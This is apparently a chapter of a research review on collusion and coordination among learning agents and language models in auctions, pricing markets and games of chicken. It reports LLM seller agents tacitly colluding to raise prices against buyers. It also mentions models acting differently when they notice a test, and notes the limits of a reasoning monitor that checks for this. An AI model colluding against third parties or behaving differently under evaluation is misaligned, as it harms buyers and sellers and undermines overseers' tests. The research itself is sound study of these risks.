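The 63 per cent guarantee for first-price auctions counts the seller's revenue as welfare, so low prices alone cannot push welfare below that level. In the worst no-regret pattern that Feldman and colleagues found, the seller gets only 26 per cent of the item's value, but welfare is 100 per cent of the maximum because both bidders value the item equally. Even the wasteful coin toss achieves 75 per cent. The guarantee doesn't apply to the coin toss, which is not an equilibrium of a single auction, but an auditor who checked only whether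 welfare exceeded 63 per cent would find nothing wrong.

Large gaps between bids and values need not reduce welfare much either. Trivedi and colleagues point out that an auction misallocates an item only when bidders bid below value by different amounts. In one simulated group of four models with varied skills, the winner bid 19.8 per cent below its value on average, and the auction lost 1.2 per cent of welfare. In a group of two strong and two weak models, the winner bid 22.3 per cent below its value, but the loss was only 0.8 per cent. Trivedi and colleagues leave revenue to future work. They also assume that users value each answer at exactly what they pay for it, so users neither gain nor lose, whatever the bidders do.

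Revenue needs a separate guarantee, which *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue* (2014) proves for first-price auctions with a minimum price for each bidder. The seller sets that price at what a monopolist would charge the bidder alone. If the distributions of bidders' values meet a regularity condition, equilibrium revenue is at least 32 per cent of the most that any auction could raise.

The minimum price, which is 1/2 with uniform values, also limits what colluding bidders can take, because they must still pay it whenever either of them values the item at more. This happens three times in four, so the seller earns 3/8 on average, more than the 1/3 it would get from honest competition without a minimum. But the item goes unsold the rest of the time, and total welfare falls from 2/3 to 7/12 at best.

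The VCG auction extends the second-price rule to several items. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) proves that collusion in this auction never raises welfare or revenue. It also proves that collusion does not hurt bidders outside the cartel, which gives them little reason to report it.

### Where coordination prevents waste

When drivers in a game of chicken avoid a crash, their passengers and other road users usually benefit too. But sometimes the "crash" is competition that helps other people. Suppose two shops are considering opening in a town that can support only one. Each wants the other to stay out, and both lose money if both open. The shops are playing chicken, but local shoppers may do best if both open.

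Coordination can also prevent waste while hurting the seller. In the example from Roughgarden and colleagues, two bidders each pick one of two items at random. Each bidder earns 1/2 on average, and the seller also collects 1/2. If a coin toss assigned each bidder a different item, neither would face a rival and both could bid zero. Both items would sell, raising the total from 1.5 to 2, but the seller would get nothing.

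### When buyers can walk away

Sellers who collude on price can destroy value as well as take it, because some buyers respond to high prices by buying nothing. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied language models in a four-seller version of the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. At the competitive price of 1.33, fewer than 2 per cent of buyers go without the product, compared with 24 per cent at the monopoly price of 2.05. Under the market's demand formula, raising the price from the competitive to the monopoly level costs buyers about 0.66 per period but earns the sellers only an extra 0.48, so more than a quarter of the buyers' loss benefits nobody.

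Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as sellers captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72 per cent. When Lee mixed the models, the seller that did most to raise prices earned less than those that followed it. Gemini opened and settled at the highest price, while the Claude and DeepSeek sellers priced a few cents below it and earned more. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five.

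Four copies of GPT-5 Nano acting as sellers pushed prices above the monopoly level, so buyers paid more, but the sellers gained nothing. This outcome is closer to a crash in chicken than to successful collusion.

Sellers' profits can rise without buyers losing. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), language models traded electricity with one another, and the sellers' gains grew throughout the simulation while the buyers' gains shrank. When simple trial-and-error learners traded instead, the sellers' gains also grew, but the buyers' stayed about the same. Most of the sellers' improvement came from trading more electricity, not from higher prices.

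### Cooperation that leaves out the seller

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource such as network capacity. Each bidder gets a share in proportion to its bid, and everyone pays what they bid. If two bidders each value the whole resource at 2, the first one's payoff is

$$\frac{2x_1}{x_1+x_2}-x_1$$

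In the Nash equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5, receives half the resource and earns 0.50. If both bid 0.1, each still receives half but earns 0.90.

Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the equilibrium. Another prompt covered ten rounds and explained that if all agents lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep the same shares at lower cost. It suggested signaling with a low bid, and told the agents to match low bids and punish exploitation. Bids fell, and the agents ended close to the outcome with the highest combined payoff for the bidders.

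Yao and colleagues call this outcome the social optimum, but their measure leaves out whoever receives the bids. When both bids fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the recipient's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. The agents' payoffs and this revenue add up to 2 in both cases. If the bids pay for the network, lower bids only transfer 0.8 from its operator to the agents. If the bids are wasted effort, such as hours that departments spend lobbying for a share of a budget, lower bids are a net gain because less effort is wasted.

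This result follows almost directly from the prompt, so it is weak evidence that models would collude unprompted. In one round, an agent that had bid 0.1 against its rival's 0.2 decided to stay at 0.1, expecting the rival to lower its bid to 0.1 so that both would earn 0.90. But the rival was already earning 1.13, so it had a reason to do so only if it cared about later rounds or about fairness. In a related game where the agents chose how much to produce, cooperation weakened near the end and stopped in the last round, as it would among self-interested players. Cooperation also failed when the agents could see only the sum of the others' choices, and when their values were far apart.

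### Collusion that lowers prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) modelled two sellers on a shopping site who each set a price and bid for one sponsored position in the search results. A share $\theta$ of shoppers considers only the sponsored product, while the rest consider both products. The platform collects the advertising payments and a commission on sales.

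When the sellers compete, a higher $\theta$ makes the sponsored position more valuable, so they bid more for it. Advertising adds to the cost of each sale, which pushes up prices. Colluding sellers would bid almost nothing, because each would still win the position half the time. The price that maximises their joint profit falls as $\theta$ rises, since a shopper who sees only one product is more likely to buy nothing.

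Zhao and Berman prove that collusion raises prices, as usual, when $\theta$ is below a threshold between 0 and 1. Above that threshold, collusion lowers prices because the savings on advertising outweigh the loss of price competition.

In the simulations, Q-learners charged about 1.70 when every shopper considered both products, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. When $\theta$ was high, they charged less than the competitive price, and both shoppers and sellers did better than under competition. The platform could also gain if commissions on the extra sales exceeded the advertising revenue it lost.

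This is a narrow defence of collusion, because collusion helps shoppers only by removing a cost that the advertising auction added. In the paper's results, the fully collusive price is never below what competing sellers would charge without the auction. The benefit also requires impatient shoppers, and few may be impatient enough. Zhao and Berman cite a study in which the median shopper considered 15 products.

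Zhao and Berman also examined results for 2,382 search terms on Amazon. More algorithmic pricing was associated with lower prices in markets where shoppers searched little and higher prices where they searched more. This correlation fits the model but doesn't establish causation. They also had to infer which sellers used algorithms from how closely each seller's prices followed the market average.

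Shoppers can fare much worse when the platform is one of the learners. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which AI agents with exploitable biases shop for consumers. When only the sellers learned to exploit those biases, consumers' gains from trade rose by 9.6 per cent. Those gains fell by 27.0 per cent when only the platform learned, and by 37.1 per cent when both did. The platform's rankings determined which products appeared where the biases were strongest, and the sellers learned to turn those positions into sales.

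### Three measures of welfare

People who agree on whose payoffs count can still disagree on how to combine them. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare several measures, including the sum of the payoffs, the payoff of the worst-off player, and the product of the players' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. The table applies these three to the chicken matrix used here, treating a crash as the failure to agree and using average payoffs where chance is involved.

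| Outcome | Payoffs (A, B) | Sum | Worst-off player | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 6, 6 | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| Best mediated rule | 5.25, 5.25 | 10.5 | 5.25 | 27.6 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4.67, 4.67 | 9.33 | 4.67 | 21.8 |
| Coin toss over who yields | 4.5, 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| B always yields | 7, 2 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| Crash | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual swerving ranks first on all three measures, although self-interested drivers would not stick to it. Tossing a coin to decide who yields ranks above having B always yield on the other two measures, but not on the sum. The product also depends on what happens without an agreement. If the drivers would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, each expects a payoff of 4.67, so neither would gain from the coin toss, which has an expected payoff of 4.5.

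When the players' stakes differ, the best outcome can depend on the measure used. Suppose A drives an ambulance and gets 12 instead of 7 by going first. The sum of the payoffs is then highest when B yields, at 14 against 12 if both swerve. But mutual swerving still gives the worst-off player more, 6 against 2, and yields a higher product, 36 against 24.

Stastny and colleagues warn that agents trained on different standards of fairness can fail to cooperate even when each standard is reasonable. They tested this in a game where two agents collect coins and the most productive arrangement favours one of them. Some agents maximised the sum of payoffs, and others also penalised inequality. On a scale where zero means cooperation failed, pairs with the same standard scored 0.82 and 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.92 with the roles assigned one way and only 0.12 with the roles swapped. Two agents that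 could follow either standard scored 0.91.

In the uniform auction, whether competition or a cartel that always picks the higher-value bidder does better depends more on whether the seller is included than on which measure is used. With the seller included, the two tie on the sum, at 2/3, and competition scores higher on the other two measures because the cartel leaves the seller with nothing. If only the bidders are included, the cartel scores higher on all three.

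### What an evaluator has to specify

Before calling an outcome cooperative, an evaluator should list everyone it affects, including people who aren't players, such as shoppers or, in a government auction, taxpayers. The evaluator also needs to check whether each payment goes to someone or is wasted.

Whether a party gains or loses also depends on the alternative used for comparison, so evaluators should state it. Low advertising bids may help shoppers compared with an expensive bidding war, but not compared with a site that sells no sponsored positions. An evaluator who reports a single welfare figure should name the measure and show each party's payoff beside the figure.

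Who gains and who loses also depends on how many rounds are counted. If two drivers take turns yielding, the one who yields gets 2 in that meeting, but both average 4.5 over many meetings. A one-round test cannot distinguish turn-taking from an arrangement in which the same driver always yields.

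## How the choices of the agents' owners shape the outcome

An advertiser picks a bidding program, tells it what an advertisement is worth and keeps the profit. The advertiser may also decide whether the program can deal with rival bidders. These decisions form a second game, which researchers call a meta-game. The players are the owners, their moves are the settings they give their agents, and their payoffs are what the agents earn. In Hutter's work on chicken, choosing a cleverer learner left the owners with the same conflict over who yields. In auctions and markets, the owners' choices can raise or lower prices substantially.

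### Telling an agent the wrong value

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that whether an owner does best by telling its agent its true value depends on the auction. In the paper's model, two owners each enter a value once. Their no-regret agents then bid in a long series of auctions for identical items, never bidding above the value entered.

Suppose the owners enter values of 1 and 0.5, the auction is second-price, and both agents use multiplicative weights. The first agent soon learns that any bid above 0.5 wins. The second agent then loses whatever it bids, so all its bids earn zero and their weights stop changing. It keeps bidding across the range from 0 to 0.5, with no regret, because no bid in that range would have won. The winner therefore pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.50.

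Suppose owner A's true value is 0.4, owner B's is 0.5, and B enters its true value. If A also enters its true value, its agent always loses. If A enters 1 instead, the agents behave as before, and A wins every auction at about 0.27, for a profit of 0.13. If the owners had bid their true values themselves, B would have won and paid 0.40. A's false entry therefore gives the item to the owner who values it less and lowers the seller's revenue by about a third.

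B could win the item back by entering an even higher value, but B would then pay about half of whatever A had entered. If A entered 10, B would pay about 5 for an item worth 0.5. In equilibrium, one owner exaggerates as much as possible and the other accepts losing, and either owner can take either role. The seller gets about half of what the losing owner entered. That owner could enter any low value and still lose, so Kolumbus and Nisan could not predict the revenue.

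In a first-price auction, the winning agent pays its own bid, so it keeps trying lower ones. When it bids below the losing agent's value of 0.5, the losing agent can outbid it and make a profit. This gives the losing agent feedback it lacks in the second-price auction, and its bids stay close to its value. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based no-regret agents settle into a stable long-run pattern, the one with the higher entered value wins and pays about the value entered for the other. The owners therefore face roughly the same outcome as in a second-price auction between truthful bidders. If A enters 1 when its value is 0.4, it wins at 0.5 and loses 0.1 each time, so it is better off entering its true value.

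The textbook advice for the two formats is therefore reversed when no-regret agents do the bidding.

| | Bidding in person | Entering a value into a no-regret agent |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | Bid below the true value | Enter the true value |
| Second-price auction | Bid the true value | Exaggerating can pay |

The revenue ranking of the two formats also reverses. With truthful entries of 1 and 0.5, the seller gets about 0.50 from the first-price auction and 0.27 from the second-price one. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners produced the opposite ranking, but their bidders had equal values. A seller who doesn't know which learners the bidders use can't tell which format will raise more.

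Changing either the agents or the auction can fix the problem with second-price auctions. In earlier work that Kolumbus and Nisan cite, agents learned to bid their values after first bidding at random for a long time. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) changes the auction so that a lower bidder sometimes gets the item. The losing agent then learns which bids are worth making, and owners again do best to enter their true values, but some items go to bidders who value them less.

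The good result for first-price auctions covers only a single item. Kolumbus and Nisan also studied a first-price auction for two advertising positions, the lower of which gets half as many clicks. Both owners value a click at 1. If both report this value to their agents, each earns about 0.52 and the seller gets 31 per cent of the total value. In equilibrium, one owner reports the highest value it can and earns 0.83, the other reports 0.54 and earns 0.50, and the seller gets only 11 per cent. If both report high values, both lose money, so the owners are in a game of chicken over who gets to exaggerate. The formulas behind these figures fit the simulations well, but Kolumbus and Nisan could not derive them from the learning rule.

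### Why an agent's false payoffs change its rival's play

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) extended the analysis to other kinds of games, including a variant of matching pennies. The first number in each cell of its payoff table is the row owner's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

The only equilibrium is mixed, and the average play of no-regret agents approaches it. The row agent plays top in two-thirds of rounds. The column agent plays left in 40 per cent of rounds, which leaves the row agent indifferent between its actions. The row owner's average payoff is 1/5 and the column owner's is 1/3.

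Suppose the row owner tells its agent that the prize of 2 is only 1. Top is now less attractive to the row agent, so in the new equilibrium the column agent plays left half the time. The row agent's own mixture stays the same, because that mixture depends on the column owner's payoffs. But the row owner still gets 2 from top and left, which now occurs more often, so its average payoff rises to 1/3.

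The column owner can do something similar. If it enters 1 in place of its 3 while the row owner also enters 1, both gain, averaging 1/2 and 1/4. But neither owner would keep that entry. In the equilibrium of the owners' game, the row owner enters 3 and the column owner enters 1/3, and they earn 1/5 and 1/3, the same as if both had told the truth. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this always happens in two-action games where the players' interests are opposed in this way.

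Competing producers earn less when they both understate their costs to their agents. Suppose two firms choose how much to make, the price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each makes 1/6 and earns 1/36. If only one firm tells its agent the cost is 3/8, that agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both firms understate their costs, they end up stating 2/5 and earning only 1/50 each. Buyers benefit because the price falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

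In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, misreporting can also leave both owners better off than the truth would. One player has a dominant action but would earn more if it could commit to a different one, and its owner can create that commitment by misstating a payoff to its agent. An owner in chicken could tell its agent that swerving is worse than a crash, which is a form of the commitment Schelling described.

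### Agents that can pay each other

An owner can't gain by misreporting its value in a first-price auction for one item, but it can gain by paying its rival. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), each owner chooses a payment rule before the bidding starts. The rule sets how much the owner's agent will pay each of the other agents after a round, depending on the bids, and it stays fixed while the agents learn. An auction is stable if paying nothing is an equilibrium for the owners.

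Let the owners' values be $v_1$ and $v_2$, with $v_1$ higher. Without payments, the first agent wins at a price of about $v_2$, so owner 1 earns $v_1-v_2$ and owner 2 earns nothing. Suppose owner 1 offers to pay $\eta$ whenever the second agent bids zero. That agent can now collect $\eta$ without winning, so it never bids above $v_2-\eta$, and the first agent can win for certain at that price. In the resulting equilibrium, the second agent bids zero with probability $(v_1-v_2+\eta)/v_1$. After subtracting the payments, owner 1 earns

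$$v_1-v_2+\frac{\eta\,(v_2-\eta)}{v_1}$$

The last term is positive for any payment between zero and $v_2$. Owner 1 therefore always gains by paying something, which is why the first-price auction isn't stable. The best payment is $v_2/2$.

Suppose the two owners value the item at 1 and 0.5, and owner 1 pays owner 2 0.25 each time owner 2's agent bids zero. Owner 1 then earns 0.56 instead of 0.50, and owner 2 earns 0.25 instead of nothing. By the paper's formulas, the seller's average revenue falls from 0.50 to about 0.10. Owner 2's agent wins 18 per cent of the auctions, which reduces welfare by 9 per cent. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that first-price auctions are unstable for any number of mean-based no-regret bidders. With two bidders, both owners are better off and the seller earns less revenue in every equilibrium of the payment game.

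Second-price auctions are even easier to rig. Owner 1 commits its agent to pay a huge sum if it ever bids anything other than its full value, so the agent learns to bid its full value. No rival can then win at a profit, so a tiny payment is enough to get the rivals to bid zero. The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, but in the long run the seller gets nothing.

This arrangement needs no agreement, unlike the bidding rings that McAfee and McMillan studied. One owner sets a payment rule, and the rival's agent learns that it earns more by bidding zero. Antitrust law restricts payments between competing firms, but Kolumbus and colleagues point out that trading bots on blockchains already pay to have their transactions carried out first, and that these payments face little regulation.

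Payments can also improve a bad outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma where two no-regret agents defect and earn 1/3 each, one owner can pay the other's agent slightly more than 1/3 to cooperate. The total rises from 2/3 to 2, and both owners gain. When there are only two owners, neither is ever worse off in an equilibrium with payments than they would be without payments, because each can cancel the other's payments by returning them.

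The same method would work in chicken. Suppose B's agent always yields and earns 2 while A's earns 7. B could commit its agent to swerving by promising A a large payment if the agent goes straight, and could offer A's agent 1.1 for swerving. A's agent would then get 7.1 for swerving and 7 for going straight. Both agents would swerve, which gives the highest combined payoff in the matrix, and B would keep 4.9. A milder version of the original conflict would remain, because each owner would still rather receive the payment than make it.

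### Agents with a taste for risk

Owners can also choose how much risk an agent takes. In *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025) modelled this with agents that maximise the average of $(v-b)^\eta$ rather than of the profit $v-b$, where $\eta$ measures the taste for risk. An agent is risk-neutral if $\eta=1$ and risk-seeking if $\eta$ is higher, in which case it bids lower to make a larger profit when it wins. Two identical agents with uniformly distributed values both bid $v/(1+\eta)$.

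The owners themselves care only about average profit. The researchers computed what each owner would earn in a first-price auction with values between 0 and 100. The most risk-seeking agent they offered had $\eta=1.25$.

| | B's agent is risk-neutral | B's agent is risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent is risk-neutral** | 16.7, 16.7 | 18.0, 17.1 |
| **A's agent is risk-seeking** | 17.1, 18.0 | 18.5, 18.5 |

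Each owner does better with the risk-seeking agent, whichever agent the other owner chooses. An agent known to bid low leads its rival to bid lower too, and the gain from this outweighs the profit lost in the auctions it fails to win. Both owners therefore pick the most risk-seeking agent available, and their profits rise by about 10 per cent. The bidder with the higher value still wins, so the owners' extra profit comes entirely from the seller, whose revenue falls by about 11 per cent.

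These low bids can arise without punishment, agreement or learning error, so bids below the equilibrium of a single auction do not by themselves prove that the agents are colluding. However, the calculation assumes that each agent knows the other's attitude to risk and bids the best response to it. It also ends at 1.25 only because the researchers offered no higher value.

In an all-pay auction, where losers pay their bids too, Bichler and colleagues report that owners choose risk-averse agents. They say this raises profits, but in their table of payoffs, two owners with the most risk-averse agents earn 14.2 each, while two with risk-neutral agents earn 16.5 each.

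### Choosing how a pricing agent learns

Most studies of algorithmic collusion give all the sellers the same settings. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, asked whether competing owners would choose such settings themselves. Each of two owners chose a Q-learner's learning rate, discount factor and constant rate of random trials from 1,000 combinations. The researchers simulated each of the one million pairings 40 times and scored the owners on average profit over 40,000 rounds, including the early rounds before the agents had learned much.

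Carissimo and colleagues found a single equilibrium, in which both owners choose the same settings and prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Its agents choose at random 28 per cent of the time and have a discount factor of 0.22, far below the 0.99 of Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders. Higher joint profits required settings that at least one owner would want to change. They conclude that strong collusion between Q-learners requires someone to choose the settings jointly, as a platform that supplies software to all its sellers could do.

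This is encouraging for buyers, but the owners could not choose agents that gradually reduce their random trials, as Calvano and colleagues' sellers did. The study therefore doesn't directly show that competing owners would reject that design. It also counts profits from the first round, which penalises long training, whereas a firm could train its agent in a simulation before using it.

Owners can keep prices high for a while even if their agents are certain to reach the competitive price eventually. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) analyses owners who choose only how fast their agents learn. In its example, each seller earns 8 if both charge a high price and loses 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Each seller does better with the low price whatever the other charges, and both agents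 gradually move towards it.

A seller gains 1 by cutting its price if its rival's price is high, and 2 if its rival's price is low. An agent that cuts quickly therefore increases what the rival's agent gains by cutting, which ends the profitable period sooner. If the rival's agent learns at speed 1 and both agents start out charging the high price 90 per cent of the time, an owner's best choice of speed is about 0.91. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that in some markets of this kind both owners choose slow learners in equilibrium. If undercutting a high price gains more than matching a low one, each owner always wants a faster agent, and high prices disappear sooner.

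### Whether people hand over to a colluding algorithm

All these results come from theory or simulation and assume that owners choose perfectly. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory experiment with 300 people and let 200 of them choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Pairs of sellers set whole-number prices, and the cheaper seller got all 60 customers, who would pay up to 4. Each person played five games of many rounds, with a new partner for each game.

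One group of participants set prices unaided. Another could hand all pricing in a game to an algorithm, and a third could use it for advice and override it. The algorithm was a Q-learner that had already been trained. It charges 4, answers a price cut by charging 1, and returns to 4 once both sellers have charged 1. A seller that drops to 3 earns 180 in that round and 30 in the next, which is less in total than the 120 per round from staying at 4. The participants saw how well the algorithm had performed in an earlier experiment and practised against it.

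Between 45 and 86 per cent of participants chose the algorithm, depending on the group and the game. More people chose it when they could override it, but adoption fell over time in both groups. In the first game, prices averaged about 3.2 among people who could delegate fully and 2.5 among those with no algorithm. By the last game, the group without an algorithm had learned to collude and its prices averaged 3.1, compared with 2.7 in the full-delegation group and 2.2 in the advice group.

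Two algorithms playing each other always charged 4. But with full delegation, about half the markets paired an algorithm with a person, who often undercut it and triggered its punishment. People who could override the algorithm tended to follow its advice to punish but not its advice to return to 4. Normann and colleagues conclude that studies that assume everyone adopts the algorithm may overstate the risk of collusion. Professional pricing managers, with more money at stake and more time to learn, might use the algorithm more consistently.

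### What would settle whether the owners' game helps

Most of the theorems assume that each owner understands both agents and knows the other owner's value. Owner A's trick in the second-price auction depends on that knowledge. If B's value were 0.9 instead of 0.5, A would pay at least 0.45 on average for an item worth 0.4 to A. The agents in the theorems are also simple learners with fixed goals. Owners of language models choose a model and write a prompt, and none of the theorems here establishes which prompt is best.

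*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses a method that could be applied to self-interested learning agents. It takes a set of strategies trained in advance, simulates every pairing, and treats the table of average payoffs as a new game to solve. For bidding agents, the strategies should include truthful and exaggerated values, different attitudes to risk, and payments to rivals. Researchers could then compare each equilibrium with the outcome when every owner keeps the default settings. They would also need to record the seller's revenue, since payments between bidders that benefit both can eliminate most of it.

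An advertising exchange could test the result on real owners by randomly splitting its advertisers into two halves that bid in separate auctions. One half could change their agents' settings, and the other half would keep the defaults. If Kolumbus and Nisan are right, owners who exaggerate should profit in some second-price auctions and lose money in first-price ones. The test would have to last long enough for owners to learn from their results, because in the delegation experiment the effect of offering an algorithm reversed between the first game and the last.

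## How designers can forecast behaviour and change it

A company that runs an auction or sends out bidding agents usually has to set the rules before it knows how the agents will behave. It can forecast their behaviour from the payoffs and from trials with the agents. If the forecast looks bad, it can change the rules, how the agents interact, or the agents themselves. But many changes that prevent collisions also make collusion easier.

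### Making a forecast

To forecast behaviour, a designer first lists everyone affected, including parties such as the seller who make no choice in the game, and assigns each of them a payoff in every outcome. Rough payoffs can mislead, especially in chicken. Cobben and colleagues replaced the payoffs in their scenarios with 1,000 random sets that kept each player's outcomes in the same order. In chicken, the outcome with the highest total changed in 67 per cent of the draws, mostly because the new numbers broke exact ties. The models' average score across all games fell by 8 points, but their ranking hardly changed. A designer who is unsure of the payoffs should therefore try a range of them, and trust comparisons between agents more than absolute scores. Even a careful list can miss goals that owners keep private, such as a bidding platform's target for return on investment.

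The designer next computes the equilibria. When bidders are unequal or maximise return on investment, the equations often have no known solution, so Bichler and colleagues use equilibrium-learning software instead. The software starts with arbitrary bidding rules and repeatedly shifts each one towards whatever earns more against the others. It can then check how much any bidder could still gain by switching rules. If every possible gain is close to zero, the rules are an approximate equilibrium, but there may be others, and real agents may not reach any of them. In chicken, the calculation gives two equilibria without crashes and one with a crash in one of every nine meetings on average, which is little help to a designer who doesn't know how the agents will choose.

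The designer also needs to test the actual agents, both against copies of themselves and against different agents. In the main test by Cobben and colleagues, each model played itself. They then combined the recorded choices of different models to calculate how those models would have done together. This worked because each model chose once and knew nothing about its opponent. When different models were paired, the average share of best outcomes fell from 63 to 57 per cent. The average for chicken fell by only 1 point, but Qwen3 8B, which had often crashed into its own copy, scored 19 points higher with other partners, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 8 points lower. This method doesn't work for repeated games, where agents respond to each other, so the designer has to run every pairing.

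The mix of agents will also change as owners abandon the ones that earn little. *CoopEval* simulates this by starting with equal shares of six models and increasing the shares of those that earn more over 1,000 steps. In one of its games, the model that earned the second most in the original mix ended up second from last.

Trials can mislead if models behave differently when they notice a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model read the reasoning of ten of the models they tested, and it found signs of this in only 9 of 2,666 cases. But this method can only detect what a model writes down, and for half of the models only summaries of the reasoning were available.

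Random variation between runs is easier to deal with. A noisy game such as chicken may need about 150 runs per pairing, though a large set of different scenarios also helps. When Cobben and colleagues ran 278 scenarios five times each, about one outcome in twelve differed from the usual one for its scenario, but each model's overall score varied by only a point or two. More runs won't remove a bias that all the runs share, such as the effect of the prompt's wording. Because new versions of a model can behave quite differently, the designer should keep the trials and repeat them before each upgrade. Rivals may change their models without notice, so the designer should check even a good forecast against the agents' actual behaviour.

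### Changing an auction's rules

A seller can't predict from theory alone whether a first-price or a second-price auction will raise more from learning bidders, because the answer depends on how they learn. A minimum price is more dependable because it limits the seller's loss whatever the reason for low bids, though the item sometimes goes unsold. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won is less dependable, because it restored competition among Q-learners but didn't stop GPT-4 from bidding low. Having more bidders, and more variety among them, usually helps. An exchange that supplies bidding software could create some variety by giving customers different default settings.

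A seller could also have a mediator recommend bids, which Fu and Lin (2025) study for first-price and all-pay auctions in *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions*. They argue that coordination could stabilise bidding that might otherwise cycle when bidders learn independently, and could raise welfare or revenue. The mediator doesn't need to know the bidders' values, because it gives each bidder a rule for turning a value into a bid. The rules form a correlated equilibrium, which is easier to compute than the equilibria bidders would have to find on their own.

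The mediator does need to know how values are distributed. Fu and Lin prove that it can learn enough from a sample of past values, which may come from market research, surveys or simulations. If there are $n$ bidders and none may gain more than $\varepsilon$ by disobeying, the sample size it needs grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Doubling the number of bidders doubles the sample, and halving the permitted gain quadruples it.

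The proof relies on bids that never fall as values rise. Without this condition, a sample could be useless. Suppose a bidder with a value of 1 bids 1/2, and its rival bids 0 at every value in the sample but 1 at every other value. The first bidder always wins and earns 1/2 in the sample, but almost always loses in the actual auction. Fu and Lin show that equilibrium bidding rules are never this erratic, except at values too low to win. Their result assumes that the bidders' values are independent, and it doesn't ensure that the mediator chooses an equilibrium that suits the seller.

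### Rules for ships and aircraft

The crews of two ships meeting head-on face a problem like chicken, because each would rather hold course and let the other turn away. The international collision regulations of 1972 require both ships, if under power, to turn to starboard (right), so that they pass on each other's port side. A crew that isn't sure whether the ships are meeting head-on must assume that they are.

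Once both ships have to turn, the only question left is which way. With the payoff of 6 that two swerving drivers get, the game becomes:

| | B turns to starboard | B turns to port |
|---|---|---|
| **A turns to starboard** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **A turns to port** | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

Neither ship cares which side they pass on, as long as both choose the same one. The contest over who yields has become a coordination problem that a published rule solves.

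Making both ships turn requires a penalty for going straight as well as a published rule. In the chicken matrix, when one driver swerves, the other gets 7 for going straight and 6 for swerving. A penalty of more than 1 for going straight therefore makes swerving better whatever the other driver does. At sea, courts and licensing authorities can impose such penalties.

When two ships cross paths at an angle, the regulations assign the roles instead. The ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the second ship normally keeps its course and speed. With the chicken payoffs, this rule works without a penalty, like the rule that the first car to arrive goes ahead.

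Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft with the system come dangerously close, their units exchange radio signals and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice. The number is unrelated to flying, but it lets two identical programs make different choices. Copies of a language model could also compare numbers to decide which one yields. If yielding is a disadvantage, they should draw new numbers for each meeting so that the same agent doesn't always yield.

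In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. An air traffic controller had told one crew to descend while the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told it to climb. The crew obeyed the controller, and the other aircraft also descended, as its own TCAS instructed. Coordination rules need a clear order of priority for conflicting instructions as well as a way to choose opposite moves.

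### Adding a sentence to the prompt

Cobben and colleagues tried five ways of steering language models towards the best joint outcome. For each, they wrote a short text in four styles, including formal and moral, and added it to the scenario. Nobody enforced any contracts or paid any money. In chicken, the best joint outcome is for both drivers to swerve. The table shows what each text says in that game and how a self-interested driver who believed it should respond.

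| Intervention | Added text | Best response with the chicken payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The other party says it intends to swerve | Go straight |
| Contract | The other party has signed a binding agreement to swerve | Go straight |
| Mediator | A respected mediator privately recommends that you swerve | Go straight if the other party will follow the same advice |
| Penalty | Both parties have signed a contract, and you will pay if you don't swerve | Swerve if the penalty is above 1 |
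| Payment | The other party will pay you if you swerve | Swerve if the payment is above 1 |

Across all six games, the mediator text raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, the most of any intervention. The contract text raised it by only 3 points, and the other three interventions fell in between. The contract's weak result makes sense for self-interested players, because in a prisoner's dilemma a player scores higher by defecting, even against somebody who has to cooperate.

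In chicken, two of the interventions raised the crash rate, from 6 per cent of cases to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. Each side read that the other would swerve, and the best reply to that is to go straight. The experiment told each side about the other's promise but not about its own. A real contract would be less dangerous, because a driver who had signed one would know it and would swerve. Even so, the result is a warning to designers who let agents send reassuring messages before a contest over who yields.

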